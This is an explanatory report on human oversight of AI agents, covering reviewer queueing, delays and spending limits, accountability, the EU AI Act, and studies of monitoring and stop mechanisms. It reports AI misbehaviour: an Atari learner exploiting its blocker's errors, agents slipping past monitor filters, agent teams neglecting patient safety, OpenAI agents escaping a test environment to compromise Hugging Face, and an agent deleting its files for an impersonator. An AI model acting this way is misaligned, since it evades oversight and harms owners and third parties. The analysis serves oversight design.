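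Understanding the problem took much longer than noticing it. Technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse by activating the old code there too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards would have lost the firm some legitimate business, but the error was costing it about $10 million a minute.

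### When flags have to wait

Reaction time is how long a person takes to deal with one problem, and capacity is how many problems that person can handle in an hour. Even when a clerk is trained to respond quickly to each flag, flags can be left waiting because several may arrive while the clerk is busy with another.

In the payments example, the monitor produces 59 flags over eight hours, or about 7.4 an hour. If each takes five minutes on average, the clerk can handle 12 an hour. The clerk is busy for a little under five hours of the eight, which sounds comfortable. But flags don't arrive at regular intervals, so some have to wait. For one reviewer, a standard queueing formula gives the mean time from a flag's arrival to its resolution:

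mean time to resolution = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 7.375 flags an hour, the time to resolve a flag is 1 / (12 − 7.375), or 0.216 hours. That is about 13 minutes, of which five are the review and eight are waiting. At 11 flags an hour, the time is 1 / (12 − 11), or one hour. Increasing the number of flags by about half therefore more than quadruples the time to resolve each one.

The formula assumes that flags arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that review times are exponentially distributed, meaning that short reviews are common and very long ones are rare. It also assumes that the clerk reviews flags in the order they arrive and takes no breaks. It holds only while the service rate exceeds the arrival rate, since otherwise the queue keeps growing. The result is a long-run average, so at 11 flags an hour, a clerk who starts each morning with an empty queue will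 usually respond in less than an hour, because the backlog takes more than a day to build up fully.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents, models human review as a queue of this kind and compares the waiting time with the period in which an action can still be reversed. That comparison matters more than the average alone. Under the same assumptions, one can calculate how many flags would take longer than the 20 minutes between 10:40 and 11:00.

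| Flags per hour | Reviewers | Average review | Mean time to resolution | Flags that take over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 21% |
| 7.4 | 1 | 6.5 minutes | 32 minutes | 54% |
| 11 | 1 | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 72% |
| 7.4 | 2 | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 2% |
| 11 | 2 | 5 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 4% |

The second row shows a drawback of asking reviewers to be more careful. If the clerk spends another minute and a half on each flag, the mean time to resolution more than doubles, and over half the flags miss the deadline. A clerk who notices the queue growing may well read less, which keeps the queue short but makes the review worse.

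Waiting also depends on how much review times vary, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out in a model of people checking AI-generated work. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean time to resolution in the first row would fall from 13 minutes to nine. If reviews still averaged five minutes but had a standard deviation of ten, because a few cases took half an hour or more, the mean time to resolution would rise to about 25 minutes. A company could therefore shorten the queue by passing difficult cases to someone else after a few minutes, without reducing the total amount of work.

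*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that managers watch for overload by tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long the reviewer spends on each. When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. The paper also recommends planting known errors and comparing what reviewers catch under normal workloads with what people find when they have enough time. The difference would help a company separate mistakes that reviewers can't recognise from those they are too rushed to catch.

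### What it costs to gain time

Companies can make the agent act more slowly, delay the effects of its actions, cap what it can spend, pause suspicious actions automatically or hire more reviewers. These remedies affect different parts of the time budget, so one that shortens the clerk's queue may not help stop a nine-second deletion.

| Remedy | Would it have saved the PocketOS database? | Effect in the payments example | Main cost |
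|---|---|---|---|
| Slower agent | No, because one request was enough | At half speed, mean time to resolution falls from 13 minutes to about 7 | The agent pays 500 invoices a day instead of 1,000 |
| Delayed effects | Yes, if somebody noticed during the delay | The queue is unchanged, but the clerk has longer before the money leaves | Correct payments arrive late too |
| Spending limit | No, because the deletion involved no spending | Caps the total loss | Blocks some large but correct payments |
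| Automatic pause on flagged actions | Yes, if the rule covered deletions | A flagged payment can't leave while it waits for the clerk | About 50 good payments a day wait for 13 minutes on average |
| Second reviewer | No | Mean time to resolution falls to 5.5 minutes | Another salary, with each clerk busy on flags less than a third of the time |

Slowing an agent down removes much of the reason for using one. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They expect competition to push AI companies to remove such waits by handing the remaining human decisions to agents. A company may therefore find it hard to keep a seemingly sensible limit on agents' speed if its rivals drop theirs.

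Delaying the effect of an action is often less disruptive because the agent can keep working in the meantime. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the 48-hour delay now applied to the programming interface as well. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so the delay would almost certainly have left enough time to undo it.

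The 48-hour grace period might not be long enough for everyone. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a company that closed for the weekend could return on Monday to find that the time had run out. Delays also get in the way of people who acted deliberately. An anonymous post on Railway's support forum, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, describes a user who deleted a service and could not reinstall it because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit.

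If the bank held payments for two hours, reviewers could resolve all but about one in 10,000 flags in that time when flags arrive at 7.4 an hour. At 11 an hour, more than one in eight would still take longer than two hours, so a delay can't fully make up for having too few reviewers.

A spending limit caps the loss while people respond, though it doesn't give them more time. A company can choose the limit by multiplying how fast money could leave by how long a person realistically needs to step in. If a faulty agent could send out $5,000 a minute and the clerk needs 13 minutes, the company could lose $65,000 before anyone acts. If it can't afford that, the limit should be lower. Knight had set a $2 million limit for its account, but the limit failed because it depended on a person to notice and enforce it.

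Stock markets handle sudden falls with an automatic pause followed by human judgement. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers a second pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These "circuit breakers" stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading stops whether or not the fall is justified, and people then decide what the shares are worth.

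The pause has to respond to the right measurement. Knight needed a breaker on its own orders. A market-wide breaker wouldn't have helped, because Knight's purchases and short sales were nearly equal, so they would have had little net effect on an index. The SEC suggests a simple check that compares orders entering the system with those leaving it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a very loose threshold would have stopped the system early.

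Automatic pauses work best when a false alarm does little harm. Holding 50 legitimate payments for 13 minutes each is unlikely to bother many suppliers. In Tempe, Uber avoided automatic braking in some emergencies because braking hard for no reason is dangerous. That concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though sudden braking may not have been the cause. But Uber then relied on the operator to respond in the emergencies that left the least time.

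Hiring a second reviewer shortens the resolution times in the table, especially at 11 flags an hour, where the mean falls from 60 minutes to just over six. The model assumes that either reviewer can handle any flag, which may not be true if some cases need a specialist. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats the choice as a balance between the direct cost of each review and the cost of congestion, which rises at least in proportion to the number of cases in the queue. In the payments example, a second reviewer is worth hiring if the missed deadlines they prevent would cost more than their salary.

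Labour can become the largest expense. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for using the AI model. This is a second-hand figure for one kind of agent, but it helps explain why companies prefer to automate reviews.

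It is probably best to hold flagged payments automatically and have one clerk review them, with a second person on call when the queue gets long. Companies rarely need to delete a database in a hurry, so a long delay and a confirmation step that the agent can't complete by itself would do little harm.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

Researchers tried to reduce the labour of human intervention before today's agents existed. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans had a person watch an AI system learn to play Atari games by trial and error. Learning this way is dangerous if some errors are catastrophic, so the person blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, for example, the researchers counted shooting the player's own defensive barriers as a catastrophe.

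The person did the blocking for about four hours. Saunders and colleagues then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over. In the simpler cases, the person and the program together prevented every catastrophe, and the AI system still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were harder to recognise, the program reduced them but didn't eliminate them. The AI system came across situations in which the program made mistakes, and it learned to exploit those mistakes.

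Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour the method would need elsewhere, and concluded that their version would need an infeasible amount in more complex environments. The total labour is the time a person spends on each action multiplied by the number of actions they have to watch. The blocker needs enough examples of catastrophes to learn from, so if catastrophes are rare, the person has to watch a very large number of harmless actions to collect those examples.

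Suppose a blocker for the payments agent needed 1,000 examples of bad payments, and a clerk took one minute to judge each payment. If one payment in 100 were bad, the clerk would have to review 100,000 payments, which would take about 42 working weeks. If the agent improved so that only one in 1,000 were bad, the review would take more than eight years. This kind of training data therefore takes longer to collect as agents become safer.

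Language models have since removed much of this work, because they can judge an action from written instructions without first seeing thousands of examples. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions this way, so people can concentrate on the cases it passes to them. But people can end up reviewing only a tiny share of what is flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, and that people review about 50. At that rate, people would need about 38 years to review one week's flags.

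Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people choose those 50, so the flags people read are probably much more important than a random sample. This uses reviewers' limited time well if the filters work. But if an agent exploits a weakness in the filters, as the Atari system did with its blocker, the case may never reach a person, and faster reviewers won't help.

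## Who may intervene and who answers for the result

Suppose the bank releases the second $4,200 while a clerk with a working pause button is on duty. The finance director will reasonably ask why the clerk didn't press it, but the answer may have more to do with the people who chose the screen, the permissions and the number of reviewers.

### The argument from the pause button

The argument for holding the clerk accountable for the loss is that the clerk could see the problem, could understand it, had the means and authority to stop the payment, and had enough time, but let the payment go anyway. The first four premises closely match Passi and Singh's conditions for effective oversight.

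This argument also assumes that stopping the payment was the clerk's job. A colleague from marketing who happened to glance at the screen might have met all four conditions without owing anyone an explanation.

The company can reasonably ask anyone who was watching the agent to explain what they saw and did, but whether they deserve blame depends on the premises having been true at the time.

In hindsight, it is easy to misjudge what an observer could see. Investigators know which two invoices to compare, but at 10:40 those were two lines among hundreds. "Could see" should mean that the screen put the evidence in front of a reasonably attentive person. Knight Capital's staff had warning emails, but nobody had told them to treat these as alarms. The operator in the Tempe crash is a harder case, because she could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. She bears some responsibility,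 and so does Uber, which gave her a task that people do badly.

A company can check "could understand" by testing people. In a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight of AI, describes a company that hands its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm it has instructed them. He says the company would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked, which is slower and more expensive. If a company planted duplicate invoices in the queue and most of its clerks missed them, it would be hard to blame one clerk for missing a real duplicate.

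The authority to stop an agent and the means to do it often belong to different people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and a halt at one can leave work running at another. For example, a payments clerk may control the agent's program, but only the bank can cancel a payment it has already accepted.

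California's rules for oil refineries offer a sensible way to divide authority. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could similarly let anyone flag a payment and give the clerk on duty the power to hold it. It would also have to tolerate some mistaken holds, because a clerk who gets into trouble for every needless one doesn't have much authority in practice.

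The last premise, time, depends heavily on staffing. With one reviewer, about one flag in five misses the bank's 20-minute deadline, even if the clerk works diligently. If the duplicate is among those flags, the clerk may have done nothing wrong. The manager who chose to have only one reviewer accepted that some flags would miss the deadline.

| Premise | What to check afterwards | Who has to explain if it was false |
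|---|---|---|
| Could see | Whether the screen showed both invoices together | Whoever designed the display and set the flags |
| Could understand | Whether clerks recognise similar duplicates in a test | Whoever trained the clerk and assigned the job |
| Had means and authority | Whether the clerk could hold the payment without asking a manager | Whoever set the permissions |
| Had time | When the flag arrived and how many others were waiting | Whoever decided on staffing and payment deadlines |

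A clerk could abuse this reasoning by blaming the screen for every mistake. The company can guard against that by asking clerks to report conditions that make the job impossible. A clerk who knew the queue was too long and kept quiet shares some of the fault, while one who had already warned the manager has a good defence.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Laux cites the two Boeing crashes in which an automated system kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. People at first blamed the pilots, who in his view had no chance.

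"Liability sponge" is a related term from Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who absorbs legal liability. As Perez recounts, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price adopted it in an article on humans in the loop. They warn that designers have a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person has no effective way to act.

The company could easily turn the payments clerk into a liability sponge by requiring the clerk to click to approve each of the day's 1,000 payments. The clerk would catch few errors but would be recorded as the approver of every wrong payment.

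The arrangement can also mislead customers. Laux says people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively.

There is still a good case for naming somebody to answer for the result. In the same podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argues that people who rely on a business, such as loan applicants, expect somebody to be accountable for what it does to them. Laux adds that harm may be very hard to put right if nobody is accountable. A supplier with a complaint needs a person who has to reply. Someone who expects to explain the result also has a reason to check more carefully, though there is little direct evidence of how much this helps people who supervise agents.

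This reply supports naming a person, but not necessarily the clerk. The company could name a manager who controls the budget, permissions and staffing, and who must explain any serious error and arrange the remedy. The clerk would answer only for what they could see and do. The company itself should repay anyone it has harmed, even if it never works out which employee was at fault. Otherwise, whether a supplier gets its money back could depend on a dispute inside the company's finance department.

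### When anyone could have pressed the button

Sometimes all four premises seem to hold for a whole crowd, and nobody acts. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

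The riders needed no permission or special knowledge to press the button. But pressing it was nobody's job, and they may not have noticed the button or thought of using it. When everyone present can stop a machine, it may also be impossible to trace responsibility to anyone afterwards.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could use the buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign worked, but a reminder is easy to give. The extent of the inaction in the first incident seems unusual. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

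Giving someone the job of intervening doesn't guarantee that they will do it either. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, the pilots are required to break off the landing and climb away, and they have the training and controls to do so. According to research that Perez cites, they do this in only about 3% of such cases. Punishing one crew after an accident won't do much to change a habit this common. An airline would have to find out why its pilots continue to land and change what it rewards.

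### Diffused responsibility among AI agents

Agents in teams can also leave a problem for somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but the software couldn't do both.

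The teams tended to give up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only five and one for the remaining two.

An AI model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team did each of these less often than the single agent. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' safety advantage. This fits the idea of diffused responsibility, where each agent keeps to its own part of the work and leaves the overall result to others.

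| Change to the team | Average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points, too uncertain to rule out no effect |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the power to change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Even appointing a safety lead worked unevenly on two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written specification was the most reliable approach.

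The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation while attracting many views. The gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Diffused responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well but the recommender results less well. All the models came from one company, and the safer sepsis software generally cost more to use because it treated more patients.

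None of this shows that naming a safety lead would work equally well among people. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, which may explain why an agent stays within its assigned task. A clerk may keep quiet for different reasons, such as fear of annoying a manager or a belief that a colleague has already reported the problem. A company could test this by naming one person to watch the payments agent on some shifts, having everybody share the job on others, and comparing how many planted errors get through.

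Given these results, a company whose agents work in a team shouldn't assume that an agent will tell a human when it notices a problem in another agent's work. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, it's possible that neither will treat catching duplicates as its job.

### Visibility and accountability

A manager who has to explain a wrong payment needs to know what happened. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "visibility" as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. It examines three ways to provide this information. Agent identifiers show others that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses the agent's activity as it happens. Activity logs keep a record of it for later.

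In the duplicate invoice example, the bank could use an identifier to see which agent had sent the payment. A monitor could flag the second $4,200, and a log would preserve the details of both payments. All three would help an investigator. But suppose the agent tries to recover the money by deducting it from the wrong supplier's next bill. That supplier could have nobody to complain to, even if the company had a complete record of the deduction.

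Chan and colleagues see visibility as distinct from accountability but as a way to help hold people accountable. They warn that their measures could harm privacy and concentrate power, so they call for further study before anyone adopts them.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for this gap in public descriptions of agents. It examined 63 sources, including 46 research papers, and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described.

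| Safeguard | Clearly present | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The sources described monitoring far more clearly than ways to question or repair an action. Only one source, a general work on designing AI that people can challenge, gave a clear way to contest an action, and it didn't describe a running agent. Validation counted as independent only if the checker was separate from the agent or used meaningfully different evidence. For example, a payments clerk needs to see the bank's records as well as the agent's notes.

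These counts don't measure how many agents lack the safeguards, because the audit covered only public disclosure and a company may have controls it doesn't describe. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did the main coding without a second coder to check it. Appeals are also barely relevant to a research paper on how well agents use websites. Many sources mentioned safeguards but gave too few details to count as clear.

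The limit to public information matters less for some safeguards than for others. A rollback system works even if outsiders have never heard of it, but a complaints procedure is almost useless if the affected supplier can't find it. Its absence from public documents is therefore itself a problem.

More detailed logs wouldn't solve this, and they could expose employees' messages or customers' data to people who don't need to see them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the same action, with a shared identifier linking the views. The developer may need every tool call, while the supplier may need to know only what the agent deducted, who authorized it, which company is responsible and how to get the deduction corrected.

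### What stops harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database and excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%.

Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. Managers, officials and judges made most of these decisions, and they would rarely have been watching the system at the time.

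For each incident without a stop, Perez asked what had been missing. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had one ready to use. He judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those cases and technology in 126.

These totals are a poor guide to agents, which account for only 120 of the 1,213 incidents. When agentic systems lacked a usable stop, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Of the 30 technical cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six software agents.

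The figures also imply that people had an unused way to stop the agentic system in 47 of the 82 incidents in which it kept running (57%), compared with 35% of all the incidents without a stop. Perez counted a stop as available if somebody could have activated it, which doesn't establish that this person understood the danger or had time to act. The difference therefore supports the argument from the pause button less than it first appears to. The 47 cases are worth investigating, but the count doesn't show that someone was to blame in each.

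The coding is also uncertain. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently sorted the incidents. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Such scores can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here for what stopped the system. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hardest cases himself. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

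Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. Perez's rules don't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. He therefore records no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a shopping mall, although the mall docked its robots within days. He does count Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash, even though it came too late to save the pedestrian.

His finding about missing authority also depends heavily on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledged that platforms can't reliably screen out such material in advance, and someone who gave that difficulty more weight would class many of these cases as technical. The database also leaves out most harms that people quietly prevented, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail.

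### What the law requires

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI for requirements about stopping a system. Seven contain a binding requirement, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system that is already running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's law on AI. None fully specifies who coordinates a halt, what evidence people must preserve or when the system may resume.

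The count makes the law look somewhat sparser than it is. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and several others are voluntary policies with no legal force. Still, no American law in the survey gives anyone a specific power to halt a running AI system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest legal version of the argument from the pause button. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put their name on them, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly and override it. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

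Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also ensure that the people overseeing it are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

These rules cover whether a person can see, understand and act, but Article 14 sets no minimum time that a person must be given to respond. Perez notes that it also doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt fails or turns out to be unnecessary. Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state" either. Halting the payments agent could leave money in transit and an invoice marked unpaid, which doesn't seem safe.

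Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the payments agent anyway. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but only some are high-risk, depending mainly on their use. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

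The high-risk rules are not yet in force, even for the recruitment agent. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements that include Article 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

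Systems on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for some time.

Even for high-risk agents, it may be hard to tell who is responsible, because one company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third use it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to pass on information won't solve it. The companies could reduce the problem by stating in their contracts who can halt each part of the system, who investigates a failure and who pays for it. An outsider who suffers harm should be able to complain to the company using the agent without first working out which supplier was at fault.

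### When outsiders stop an agent

Sometimes whoever stops an agent doesn't know whose it is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face could defend its own systems without authority over the agents, but it couldn't ask anyone for an explanation or a remedy until it knew who had been running them. Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues describe would help with ordinary agents, but would be less reliable for agents that have escaped their owner's controls, since those agents might not carry them.

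Letting outsiders stop an agent or give it other orders would create a different danger, because it would make the agent easy to sabotage. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. At the stranger's request, it shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

A company can let outsiders protect themselves without giving them control of its agent. A supplier should be free to block the payments agent from its own systems, and should have the name of someone at the company who can put a disputed deduction on hold. The supplier shouldn't be able to stop payments to everyone else.
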